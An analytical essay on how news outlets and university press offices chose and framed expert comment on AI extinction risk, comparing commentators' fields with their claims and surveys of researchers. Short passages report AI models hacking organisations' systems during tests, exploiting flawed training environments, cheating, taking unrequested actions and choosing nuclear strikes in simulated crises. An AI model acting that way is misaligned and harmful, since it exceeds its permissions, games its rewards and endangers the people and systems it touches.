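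Cohn then predicted that human-level AI would probably need more traditional reasoning methods as well as language models, which would give his own field a continuing role. Schroeder de Witt, who was recruiting security researchers to work on AI safety, likewise thought the debate paid too little attention to security. Neither remark was improper, because people tend to see the importance of what they study, but a reporter would not find that kind of interest on most declaration forms.

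The worst mismatches between expertise and subject are in the comments on motives. Aitken thought the talk of superintelligence was "serving as a distraction technique" for big technology companies while governments were drafting rules. Véliz wrote of pressing issues "that CEOs of certain companies do not want to face". Thomas found it unusual for industry leaders to ask for regulation and warned readers to watch for "anti-competitive special pleading". None of the three offered the kind of evidence such claims need. Training in ethics prepares someone to ask who should answer for a harmful system, but it doesn't show them what an executive intends.

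The suspicion of a commercial motive was reasonable, since companies do lobby for rules that suit them. But facts available that day count against it as a general explanation. Many signatories were academics with no company to protect, and Hinton had resigned from Google a month earlier. Meta's leaders did not sign, although a useful distraction should have suited Meta as well as its rivals. Thomas's version is the most defensible because he asked readers to watch for a motive without asserting one.

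Mendez Maldonado made a simpler mistake. He told reporters that "the document" was more nuanced than the headlines and included warnings about chemical weapons and weapons targeting. The 22-word statement mentions neither. *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction* (Reynolds, 2023), in the *Independent*, reported that CAIS had named chemical weapons and aerial combat elsewhere. In the press release, the CAIS director Dan Hendrycks distinguished immediate risks such as malicious use from the risk that future AIs "could pose a threat to human existence". A robotics lecturer is well placed to say what current machines can do, but to explain what the signatories meant, Mendez Maldonado needed to read the statement itself, and he seems to have read a different page.

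### The case for the panel

Six of the ten had AI, robotics, automated reasoning or language processing in their job titles, and all ten came from established institutions. They also disagreed with each other. Sharkey saw no existential threat, while Thomas thought nothing could be done to prevent one and suggested that people might help each other "to enjoy what is left". Surveys have found AI researchers divided on existential risk too.

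The staff also had reason to think the statement's supporters were already well represented. CAIS had given reporters Hendrycks's quotes and a list of famous names, so a roundup that repeated them would have added little. The signatories had also helped make the news, so they were not outside commentators.

Cristianini, one of the panel, criticised the statement for giving no "specific scenario" that could lead to the extinction of eight billion people. He went through the harms usually attributed to AI, including unemployment, misinformation, digital addiction and discrimination, and concluded that none would cause extinction. He recalled that senators had twice asked Altman for his worst case, and that Altman had answered only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Cristianini could imagine some abstract scenarios himself, but he thought the people making the claim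 should spell one out. He repeated this demand in a follow-up article that Gizmodo republished, where he noted that CAIS listed eight categories of risk on its website, separately from the statement.

The panel's scepticism was not unusual. On the day of the statement, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published an essay, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), in which they argued that other risks from AI were as important and more urgent, and that the greatest dangers of a technology come from the people who control it. The essay covered some of the same ground as Liakata and Véliz, in more depth.

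### The case against it

None of the ten experts listed a post or declared a project that was mainly about the risk of extinction from AI. Schroeder de Witt came closest, since he was trying to bring AI safety and security researchers together, and Cohn could explain what the models of the day lacked. But nobody listed work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, and nobody was there as a specialist in testing models for dangerous abilities, in biological weapons or in global disasters. Most of the panel worked in related fields, though the centre's own criteria include a track record in the specialism.

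Cristianini's complaint partly excuses the Science Media Centre's staff, who can't easily tell which specialists to call when a warning doesn't name a mechanism. But they could have found several possible mechanisms on the CAIS website, each with researchers who worked on it.

Excluding signatories also removes more people than excluding a research paper's authors. A paper has a handful of authors, but hundreds of people can sign an open letter they agree with, so a preference for non-signatories removes much of one side of the argument. It isn't clear that the centre's staff had such a preference, and the absence of signatories could also be due to chance. If one in ten of the specialists they approached had signed, ten randomly chosen replies would include no signatory about 35 per cent of the time. If one in four had signed, that would happen only about 6 per cent of the time. The centre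 did not publish how many people it asked, so outsiders can't tell which case is nearer the truth.

A later roundup suggests that a broader panel was possible. In October 2023, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* collected comments on a speech by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and on a government paper about the most advanced AI systems. Cohn and Liakata both commented again. The roundup also included Osborne, who had signed the May statement, and Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham, who had co-written a report on AI-enabled biological attacks that the government paper featured. Wheeler judged that the risks in the government paper "are not over-hyped".

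Stuart Armstrong, chief researcher at the alignment company Aligned AI, also commented. He used much of his comment to tell reporters that his company had made "substantial progress" on the risk in question, and linked to an article about its breakthrough. Of the experts who commented, he worked most closely on the subject, but he was also the one with a commercial interest in it.

### The 2023 claims in late 2026

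Cohn's remark about planning no longer describes the best AI models, though it was a fair description of those available at the time. AI systems now work as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps with little supervision, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That requires planning, at least inside a computer. Cohn had allowed for change, writing that the time to start preparing for much more powerful systems was "certainly now".

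His forecast that human-level AI would probably not rest purely on language models is harder to judge. Developers still build agents around language models, but they also connect them to older kinds of software, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, which is a little like the mixture he expected. His reassurance about safeguards has held up less well. He thought a system given harmful goals was only as dangerous as the actions it could perform. In 2023, chatbots mostly produced text for people to read, but agents in 2026 can run code, use websites and send messages.

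Aitken wrote that AI systems are programs that "do what they are programmed to do". That was doubtful even then. In the same roundup, Cohn described language models making up citations, which nobody had programmed them to do. As of 2026, developers monitor their agents for cheating and for actions that nobody requested. Aitken also dismissed the "imagined future capacities" of AI, but AI can now do some things that would have sounded imaginary in 2023, such as proving mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

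Thomas has the best record so far. He thought people would inevitably use AI to find ways of improving AI, and in 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. His post was in IT, so anyone strictly matching experts' fields to their claims would not have called him first about the future of machine learning. One good forecast is weak evidence, but it is a reminder that a close match between field and claim doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

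The October roundup included an example of the reverse. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at Bath, cited his own team's research to argue that language models had no emergent reasoning abilities, meaning abilities that appear without anyone building them in. He said larger models were unlikely to develop them either, and concluded that companies could deploy the models without concern about hidden dangerous abilities. His narrow claim about size may still be right, since later progress also came from new training methods. But his reassurance was much too broad, because he had studied only one way of making models more capable.

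Cristianini's request for a mechanism has had a partial answer. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described worst-case scenarios for general readers and explained p(doom), insiders' shorthand for a best guess at the probability of catastrophe. It cautioned that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. People who give a figure disagree about what it measures, since some mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Roman Yampolskiy, who signed the 2023 statement, has put his figure at 99 per cent or more. Reporters can find someone who will name a route to disaster more easily than in 2023, but they still can't check the odds. For the same reason, nothing since then has settled whether Sharkey was right to see no existential threat.

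### Three quotes in the *Daily Mail*

The *Daily Mail* ran the story on 31 May, under a subheading that called the threat "as bad as nuclear war". That phrase, which the *Mail* printed in quotation marks, is a little stronger than the CAIS headline and much stronger than the signed sentence. In *A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'*, the paper's science editor, Victoria Allen, quoted three of the ten commentators (Thomas, Aitken and Mendez Maldonado) without mentioning the centre. The only other academic she quoted at any length was David Krueger of Cambridge, who had signed the statement.

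Allen used part of one sentence from Thomas's long comment, about AI-made disinformation tipping a conflict into nuclear war, and a phrase from it also appeared as a display quote. She left out the rest of the sentence, which went on to climate change and public health, and his remark soon afterwards that such risks "can be countered and possibly controlled". She also left out his argument about superintelligent systems, so the only commentator who took extinction seriously appeared in print with a claim about present technology. Whether a fake could start a war depends at least as much on how leaders behave in a crisis as on computing. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cited the nearest later evidence, simulated crises at King's College London in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. Those models were making the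 decisions themselves, whereas Thomas was worried about people acting on false evidence.

The editing served Aitken rather well. Allen kept Aitken's view that the story of superhuman AI was unrealistic and cut her theory about technology companies, which was the part least supported by any evidence she had offered.

Mendez Maldonado's quote changed meaning in the *Mail*. He had told the centre that the CAIS document was "much more about what we do to each other" with AI than about what AI could do to people. The *Mail* left out the reference to the document, so "it's" seemed to refer to the danger itself. His mistaken description of the document then read as an expert's judgement about the risk, and Allen placed it among the views of scientists who were "more sceptical of the dangers". Her readers had no way to notice the mistake, and a reporter working from the roundup could have caught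 it only by reading the sentence he was describing.

Other reporters found a sceptic without a media centre's help. *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* (2023), published by The Star in Kenya on 30 May, contrasted the signatories' view with that of Narayanan, quoting an earlier BBC interview in which he called disaster scenarios resembling science fiction a distraction. His essay with Lazar and Howard, which gave reasons for his scepticism, came out the same day, perhaps too late for reporters to use.

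## University press offices on the same statement

The extinction statement came out overnight in Australia, and press offices at three universities there responded with comments from their own academics. RMIT University in Melbourne told reporters that AI experts thought the warning was an overreaction, while Australian Catholic University told them that an expert on its staff had signed the warning and could explain why.

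### RMIT's four "AI experts"

RMIT's press office attributed the claim in its headline, *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, to "RMIT AI experts" and printed four comments beneath it. Only Matt Duckham used the word "overreaction". He called comparing AI with climate change, war or pandemics "simply absurd" and expected the signatories to look back on the statement sheepishly. Matthew Warren called it "all hype". Lisa Given thought the risk "highly speculative" and worried that such warnings cause unnecessary panic, which is fairly close to the headline.

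Fan Yang's comment does not fit the headline. She wrote that the extent to which AI could cause extinction depends on how people design, programme, supervise and use it, and then discussed the harms that disadvantaged groups already face. She did not call the statement overblown, though she may well have thought it was.

Of the four, only Duckham gave a technical reason. He wrote that the new AI systems were "just statistical models of word frequencies". This was a poor description even in 2023. Word frequencies measure only how common each word is, whereas a language model predicts the next word from the preceding text, using billions of numbers adjusted in training. The signatories were also warning about what AI might become, so no description of that year's chatbots could have shown whether they were right.

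His forecast about the signatories hasn't come true so far. In *AI's existential crisis*, an "expert comment" that the University of Oxford published in October 2026, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) began from the fact that AI companies were warning of existential risks from their own technology. The companies' persistence doesn't make them right. Mittelstadt and Wachter argued that the public should demand more from the companies than promises of economic growth.

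### A signatory and a data scientist

Australian Catholic University announced that its ethicist Simon Goldstein "warns that AI poses an existential threat". The press office reported that he was one of two Australian signatories and was completing a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement. A media centre would probably have treated him as part of the news rather than as an outside commentator.

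Goldstein gave an argument whose steps a reader could check. He expected AI systems to become agents that make complex plans. He argued that researchers may fail to control these systems' goals because they don't understand the systems well. If the systems are more intelligent than we are and their goals conflict with ours, they could eventually replace us as the dominant form of life. The first step has held up well, since AI agents now carry out long tasks. The later steps are still conditional, and he gave no probability for any of them. According to the university, he began researching the ethics of AI after he first used ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released only six months before the statement.

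Monash University's press office offered reporters Geoff Webb, a professor of data science, with a mobile number and a quote of about a hundred words. The heading, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, matches the headline of a story by Michael Vincent for the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, so the press officers seem to have been responding to the coverage. Webb wrote that there were good reasons for concern but that "predictions of the 'end of humanity' are overblown". He didn't explain why, and went on to recommend that Australia invest in training and research, which universities are paid to provide.

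| Commentator | Field | Main claim | Claim type | View of extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Duckham, RMIT | Spatial computing, geo-AI (AI applied to geographical data) | The warning is absurd; the real harm is amplified discrimination | Present and future systems; present social harm | Rejects |
| Lisa Given, RMIT | Information science, including how people use technology to make decisions | Extinction is speculative; tools in use need regulating now | Future systems; present social harm; policy | Doubts |
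| Matthew Warren, RMIT | Cyber security, computer ethics | The warning is hype; the biggest risk is what authoritarian states do with AI | Future systems; policy | Rejects |
| Fan Yang, RMIT | Media and communication, Chinese technologies | The risk depends on design and use, and falls mostly on disadvantaged people | Future systems; present social harm | Leaves open |
| Simon Goldstein, ACU | Philosophy, ethics of AI | AI systems may pursue goals that conflict with ours, and win | Future systems | Takes seriously |
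| Geoff Webb, Monash | Machine learning, data mining | Concern is justified, predictions of doom are not; invest in skills and research | Future systems; policy | Doubts |

None of the six accused the companies of talking up extinction risk for their own ends, as Mhairi Aitken had in the London roundup. All six commented on future systems, but machine learning is a listed field only for Webb, whom Monash called simply "a Monash expert". Of the four from RMIT, Duckham best fits the label "AI expert", because his work includes applying AI to maps and location data. Given's research is on people who use such tools, and Yang studies technology's role in relations between Australia and China.

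The RMIT commentators were much better qualified to comment on AI's present harms than on extinction. Given's remark that the public is often unaware of the tools' limitations is close to her own research, and Warren's field covers deepfakes and disinformation. The press office could have written an accurate headline about their concerns over AI already in use. Instead it led with extinction, the subject on which they had the least authority, presumably because it was the news that day.

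### What a press office gains

Press officers can offer only their own university's academics, so RMIT's could not offer Goldstein and ACU's could not offer Webb. A science media centre could have put Webb, Goldstein and Given in one roundup, giving reporters a machine learning researcher, a signatory and a specialist in how people use these tools. Each press office accurately reported what someone at its university thought, but RMIT's presented the views of four people as a verdict from its experts.

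Universities value being quoted. King's College London (2024) keeps a web page listing its academics' appearances in AI coverage, including the newspapers and broadcasters that ran the stories. RMIT and Monash also put their comments on Medianet, a service that charges organisations to distribute their press releases. Monash's release ends with an invitation to call about any other topic. A press officer whose job is to win mentions has little reason to reply that the university has nobody suitable, and good reason to answer before other universities do.

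Media researchers call such material an information subsidy because it spares the reporter some work. An expert comment is an unusually complete subsidy, since the reporter can paste it in unchanged. RMIT also printed a line of topics above each comment to help reporters find the right person. Warren's topics include autonomous weapons, which his short biography does not mention. Someone who searched for that phrase would find him because of one sentence in his comment.

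### Exaggeration in university press releases

The best evidence on how university press releases affect the news comes from health research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) coded British press releases, research papers and news stories from 2011, counting a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did. Bossema and colleagues later reused this material to study quotes from outside experts.

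| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories, when the release exaggerated | News stories, when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

So most of the exaggeration was already in the universities' text. The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because some papers may be easy for anyone to overstate. But reporters rely heavily on press releases, and earlier research that Sumner and colleagues reviewed had found something similar. In a study of clinical trials, for instance, only four of 41 news stories contained spin that wasn't already in the paper's abstract.

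Exaggerated releases led to news coverage about 7 percentage points more often than the others in each of the three categories, but chance could easily explain the gap. The sample also can't rule out a gain of around 20 points, which would matter to a press officer, so the study doesn't show that exaggeration has no effect on coverage. Releases that included caveats on causal claims got no less coverage than those without, and possibly more. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility for exaggeration on the scientists, who normally approve the text, and also blamed competition between universities and the pressure on reporters to produce more in less time.

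The findings apply only partly to comments on AI. Sumner's team could measure exaggeration because each press release had a paper behind it, and an expert reaction usually has none. The headline of a release can still be compared with the quotes beneath it. On the team's seven-point scale for causal claims, "can increase" ranks one step below "increases". ACU's press office made the same step up when it wrote in the body of its announcement that Goldstein's research had convinced him AI products "could pose" an existential threat, and in the headline that AI "poses" one. RMIT's headline exaggerated in the opposite direction by presenting three people's doubts and one person's conditional answer as a joint finding. The Center for AI Safety's own press release had also gone further than the sentence its signatories signed, so a reporter that week could have received three overstated headlines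 about the 22-word statement.

When the study came out, the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre proposed treating press releases as part of the scientific publication and making authors answerable for what they contain, according to Science Media Centre NZ's *Bad media releases to blame for media’s exaggerated reporting of health findings*. A modest equivalent for expert comments would be for the press office to show every commentator the headline before release, which might have led Yang to ask for a different one.

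### Surrey on the Claude incidents, 2026

In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, mostly by simple means such as exploiting weak passwords (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The company later published a longer statement about its training and security. The University of Surrey's press office responded with a joint comment by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, whom it introduced as experts in cyber security and AI. Rogoyski was also one of the ten commentators in the London roundup of May 2023.

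This time the commentators had a document to read and drew on it. In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, Woodward and Rogoyski pointed out that Anthropic had been building training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, faster than it could vet them, and that more than 10 per cent were flawed. They also cited an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, which found that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks in an OpenAI benchmark were impossible to complete by approved means. They argued from this that people had built bad incentives and the models had followed them. This comment is much better than most of those from 2023 because the commentators' evidence and skills both match their claim.

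Woodward and Rogoyski were on less firm ground when they objected to Anthropic's description of a model "willing" to take harmful actions. They thought this misleading and alarmist, because the model was only doing "exactly what it was optimised to do". This improves on Aitken's line from 2023 that AI systems do what they are programmed to do, since it allows that the result may surprise the designers. But it isn't very reassuring. Goldstein worried that developers would fail to control what their systems pursue, and a reward with loopholes is one way that can happen, whether or not "goal" is the right word. Whether a model can want anything is a question for philosophers of mind as much as for security specialists. Woodward and Rogoyski were clearly worried too, since they went on to welcome an international agreement to slow development.

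### Calling the same person again

Rogoyski's career appears more relevant to commenting on extinction than his 2023 job title, director of innovation and partnerships, suggested. According to Archives of IT's *Interview with Dr Andrew Rogoyski*, he trained as an astrophysicist and then spent 11 years at the software company Logica, where he developed early neural networks for signal and image processing. The University of Surrey's *Andrew Rogoyski* profile also lists a secondment to the Cabinet Office, where he wrote Britain's first cyber export strategy, and a senior post in a commercial cyber security business. This experience is highly relevant to the Claude comment.

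He has also commented on other subjects. Surrey's press office published his *Why we shouldn’t worry about AI taking our jobs (yet)* in March 2023 and his *Google’s AI Mode changes how we search* in May 2025. For the UK Science Media Centre, he commented on Rishi Sunak's AI speech and on election deepfakes, the latter in *expert reaction to survey of tech experts on concerns of AI deepfakes*. Including extinction and the Claude incidents, he has commented on six subjects in three and a half years. No one has contributory expertise in all six, though a generalist with a technical background could say something sensible about each.

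Press officers have good reasons to call such a person when a story breaks. They need someone who answers the phone, writes clearly and can read the document quickly. The UK centre lists willingness and ability to talk to the media among its criteria, and Rogoyski has both. His May 2023 comment set out two plausible routes to harm in plain language.

A public record also makes a commentator easier to check. In March 2023, going by the title, Rogoyski saw no cause to worry about jobs yet. Less than three months later, he told the Science Media Centre that his "abiding concern" was AI displacing jobs so quickly that society could not adapt. This may be a reasonable change of mind, since OpenAI had released a much stronger model, GPT-4, in the meantime, and the "(yet)" in the title allowed for a later change of view. A reporter can see the change and ask him about it, which is impossible with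 somebody who has commented only once.

Tony Cohn, the Leeds professor of automated reasoning, shows the benefit of returning to the same expert when the field stays the same. He appeared in both 2023 roundups and in two from 2025, on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and on DeepSeek. Rogoyski appeared in neither of the 2025 roundups. By then Cohn was running his own tests, and he reported that DeepSeek's model still seemed weaker than OpenAI's o1 at some kinds of spatial reasoning. Unlike a newcomer, he could also revisit his own earlier view, and he acknowledged that language models had improved at common-sense reasoning, which he had doubted in 2023.

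The drawback is that the pool of commentators narrows without anyone intending it. Four of the ten commentators from May 2023 (Cohn, Rogoyski, Maria Liakata and Carissa Véliz) returned for the Sunak roundup that October. They were a small share of its more than twenty commentators, but each appearance makes the next more likely, since reporters look for experts in earlier coverage. Surrey supplied two of the ten in May 2023, Rogoyski and Oscar Mendez Maldonado, which may reflect a quick press office as much as unusual strength in the subject. Young researchers who test AI models for dangerous abilities have had less chance to become familiar names, and a press officer in a hurry will tend to call someone whose phone manner they already know.

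Declarations of interest can also go out of date when a commentator is quoted again. In May 2023 Rogoyski told the centre he had "no relevant disclosure to make", and he did not reply to the request for a declaration for the Science Media Centre roundup that October. His Surrey profile lists advisory roles with techUK, a trade association for technology companies, and with the bank NatWest. It gives no dates, so he may have taken them on later, and they have little bearing on extinction. They are more relevant to a comment on how governments and companies should pace AI development. Surrey's 2026 commentary on that subject ends with the press office's contact details but has no declaration of interests from either author.

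## Five experts as a vote: The Conversation, October 2025

In October 2025, editors at The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics and lets other outlets reprint them, asked five Australian experts for a yes or no and a few paragraphs of reasons. They published the answers as *Does AI pose an existential risk?* by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), with the count in the introduction: "Three out of five said no." London's media centre, by contrast, issued ten comments on a story in May 2023 and left reporters to work out which way opinion leaned.

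### The five answers

The table summarises what Snoswell and Shafiabady and the other three contributors wrote, with the interests they disclosed.

| Contributor and post | Answer | Main reason | Declared interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Snoswell, senior research fellow in AI accountability, Queensland University of Technology | No | Today's systems imitate reasoning, their gains cannot last, and the danger lies in people's choices | Worked on a project that OpenAI funded in 2024–25, now finished |
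| Sarah Vivienne Bentley, research scientist in responsible innovation, CSIRO (Australia's national science agency) | No | People write, fund and regulate AI, so any threat comes from people | None |
| Simon Coghlan, senior lecturer in digital ethics, University of Melbourne | No | There is little evidence that devastating superintelligence is coming soon, and talk of it distracts from present harms | None |
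| Niusha Shafiabady, associate professor in computational intelligence, Australian Catholic University | Yes | More capable models make large-scale misuse likelier and can erode human control | None |
| Seyedali Mirjalili, professor of artificial intelligence, Torrens University Australia | Yes | Military use of AI and pervasive surveillance could end in a world war | None |

Snoswell's project on measuring moral competence in AI agents is the only tie to an AI company. It's hard to say which way it would have influenced him. OpenAI might like readers to hear that AI won't destroy them, but he also called current systems "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for software that strings words together without understanding them.

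Bentley and Mirjalili voted on opposite sides but held much the same view. Bentley wrote that if there is a threat, it appears to be "human, not machine". Mirjalili worried more about people using AI to destroy civilisation than about AI taking over by itself. They seem to differ mainly on whether harm that people do with AI counts as a risk from AI, which the question did not specify.

The question also did not specify how large a chance counts as a risk. Shafiabady, who answered yes, cited surveys that put the probability at about 5 per cent and called this small "but not negligible". Coghlan answered no, but wrote that a breakthrough past the limits of current AI "cannot be ruled out". Their opposite answers may therefore reflect similar estimates of the probability.

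The experts disagreed about how fast AI was improving. Snoswell judged the gains "incremental and unsustainable" and Coghlan stressed the limits of language models, while Shafiabady thought the leading models were rapidly acquiring general abilities. AI's recent work in mathematics suggests that Shafiabady has been right so far. This weakens one of the main reasons behind two of the three noes, though it doesn't show that AI could escape human control.

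### "Will kill us all"

A New Zealand financial news site reprinted the article by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues as *Two out of five experts say artificial intelligence will kill us all*. None of the five said that. Shafiabady wrote that a catastrophe "isn't inevitable", and Mirjalili ended by describing how people could "peacefully co-exist with AI systems". The claim that AI will kill us all came from The Conversation's introduction, which listed it among claims people make about AI. The headline writer apparently combined it with the number of experts who answered yes. The reprint kept the sentence saying that three had answered no.

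The layout made matters worse by hiding the answers until readers clicked to unfold them. One reader complained in the comments that the answers did not appear on a tablet, leaving only the headline and introduction. The byline at the top omitted Bentley, one of the three who had answered no, though a note at the foot named all five. Snoswell's disclosure did not appear anywhere on the page. The coverage of ultra-processed food had similarly left out declared interests.

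Other outlets did not make the changes. Queensland University of Technology, where Snoswell works, reprinted the text as *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, and the University of Melbourne's page also kept the question.

### How much five people can tell you

Even an accurate headline about the score would have told readers little about experts in general. Suppose that a share *p* of a field would answer yes, and that someone draws *n* of its members at random. The binomial formula gives the chance that exactly *k* of them say yes:

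P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. The rest of the formula is the chance that those particular people all say yes and everyone else says no.

If 40 per cent of the experts in a field would say yes, a random panel of five has about a 32 per cent chance of a yes majority, even though most of the field would say no. The probability is about 0.230 for exactly three yeses (10 × 0.4³ × 0.6²), 0.077 for four (5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6) and 0.010 for five (0.4⁵). A random panel would need nearly 70 members to bring the chance of a yes majority below 5 per cent.

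| Share of the field that would say yes | Chance of a yes majority among five | Chance of exactly two yeses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 20% |
| 40% | 32% | 35% |
| 60% | 68% | 23% |
| 80% | 94% | 5% |

The last column applies to The Conversation's panel. Two yeses out of five is slightly more likely in a field where 60 per cent would say yes than in one where 20 per cent would. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of shares that the result doesn't clearly rule out, runs from about 5 to 85 per cent.

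That calculation is optimistic because it assumes the panel was chosen at random. Editors pick people they can reach, who have time and who write clearly. They may also look for people who will disagree, since five identical answers make a dull article. The Conversation's editors didn't explain how they found these five. If they wanted a split, the score reflects that preference, and readers can learn nothing about the field from it.

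The answers also line up with the job titles. The two who said yes work in artificial intelligence and computational intelligence, and the three who said no work in accountability, responsible innovation and ethics. If opinion had nothing to do with field, a match this neat would still occur one time in ten, so it may be a coincidence. But it is also possible that replacing one of the three who said no with a third professor of machine learning would have reversed the result.

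*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard event, gives an extreme example of how much the pool matters. Before the event, the median audience member put the chance that AI causes extinction or something similar at between 40 and 60 per cent. When AI researchers answered a nearly identical question in 2023, their median was 5 per cent. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are presumably more worried about it than most.

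### Three larger studies

Surveys can avoid a panel's small size, but they only partly avoid its other problems. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London (UCL), describes the largest survey of AI researchers. The best-known figures on extinction come from AI Impacts, a research group with an interest in existential risk, which explains its methods in its *FAQ*. The newest of the three studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), reports an expert assessment by the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

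| Study | Whom the researchers asked | Who answered | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL, June–July 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI papers on a preprint site | 4,260 in the analysis (4.3% of invitations) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
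| Queensland and MIT, late 2025 | Specialists in industry, academia, government and the community | 272 | Probability of five levels of harm within five years, for each of 24 risks | Over 10% for a catastrophic outcome from 18 of the 24 |

O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk came sixteenth. Among the researchers, 87 per cent thought the benefits matched or outweighed the risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in a separate survey.

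The ranking depends a good deal on how the coders drew their categories. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0 per cent. Combined, the two might reach 7.4 per cent, about the same as jobs, unless many answers fell into both. Karanam, the team's main coder, gives the study's answer in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because a question about someone's single greatest worry can't show that they are unconcerned about anything else.

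AI Impacts made more effort to get people to reply, paying respondents about $50, sending many reminders and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Its staff ran another survey in 2024 but had not released the results when they wrote the FAQ a year later. The 2023 figures are still the standard comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) used them as the human benchmark for 241 language models' answers to the same question.

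The Queensland and MIT team used a three-round Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel gave "dangerous capabilities", such as deception or weapons design, a 21.5 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. With practical safeguards in place, it still put five of the 24 risks above 10 per cent. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but according to Saeri and colleagues it had no influence on the data or the analysis.

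The study counts more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as "catastrophic", which is far short of extinction. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold in 2005. The University of Queensland's press office rightly includes this definition in *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), but it also quotes Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, describing the scenario as one in which "no action is taken". In the paper, people carry on with what they already do, which in most places includes some action.

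### Why the results seem to clash

One person could have given all the headline figures, even though they run from 3 per cent to more than 20 and seem to show strong disagreement. For example, a researcher might think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI eventually causes human extinction, a 20 per cent chance that it does $100 billion of damage by 2030, and a near certainty that it spreads misinformation. That researcher could sensibly name misinformation when asked for one worry, and could answer either yes or no to The Conversation's question.

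Part of the gap arises because the Delphi figures are averages, which a few very high estimates can pull up, while AI Impacts leads with the median, the middle answer. On AI Impacts' general extinction question, the median was 5 per cent and the average 16.2 per cent. The samples also differ, as many members of the Delphi panel work on AI risk, and people rarely choose to study a risk they think is negligible.

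Experts' worries about AI risk also vary with what they expect AI to be able to do. In the UCL survey, 5 per cent of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) was inevitable worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't think so. Shafiabady and Snoswell differed in a similar way.

A more serious objection is that asking researchers for a probability of extinction helps to create the estimate. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions took an existential-risk perspective, and Tim van Erven took part but later regretted it. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the format treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how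 uncertain they are.

There is good evidence that wording changes the answers. AI Impacts asked some respondents a narrower question, about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10 per cent, twice the figure for extinction from AI advances of any kind. Logically, the narrower risk can't be larger, since losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Wording affects timelines too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that two ways of asking when machines will be able to do human work gave median dates more than 69 years apart. In another study, which AI Impacts discusses, some respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction fell by almost six orders of magnitude.

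Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies that somebody who really believed in a one-in-a-million chance would type 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. She also points out that respondents who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, so committed worriers can't have produced it. But I expect people with no settled view to be the easiest to influence with a question, so her second point answers the charge of a skewed sample better than the charge of a leading question. The 5 per cent is poor evidence of how likely extinction is, but fairly good evidence that many AI researchers, when asked, won't call the chance zero.

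Both surveys of researchers are also getting old. Sandle reported a new one in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026), in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That figure measures opinion on policy, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, but it doesn't suggest that researchers have become less worried.

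### What a balanced panel would be

Editors who want five commentators to give a fair picture could choose equal numbers from each side, choose numbers in proportion to opinion in the field, or give each side space in proportion to the evidence for its view.

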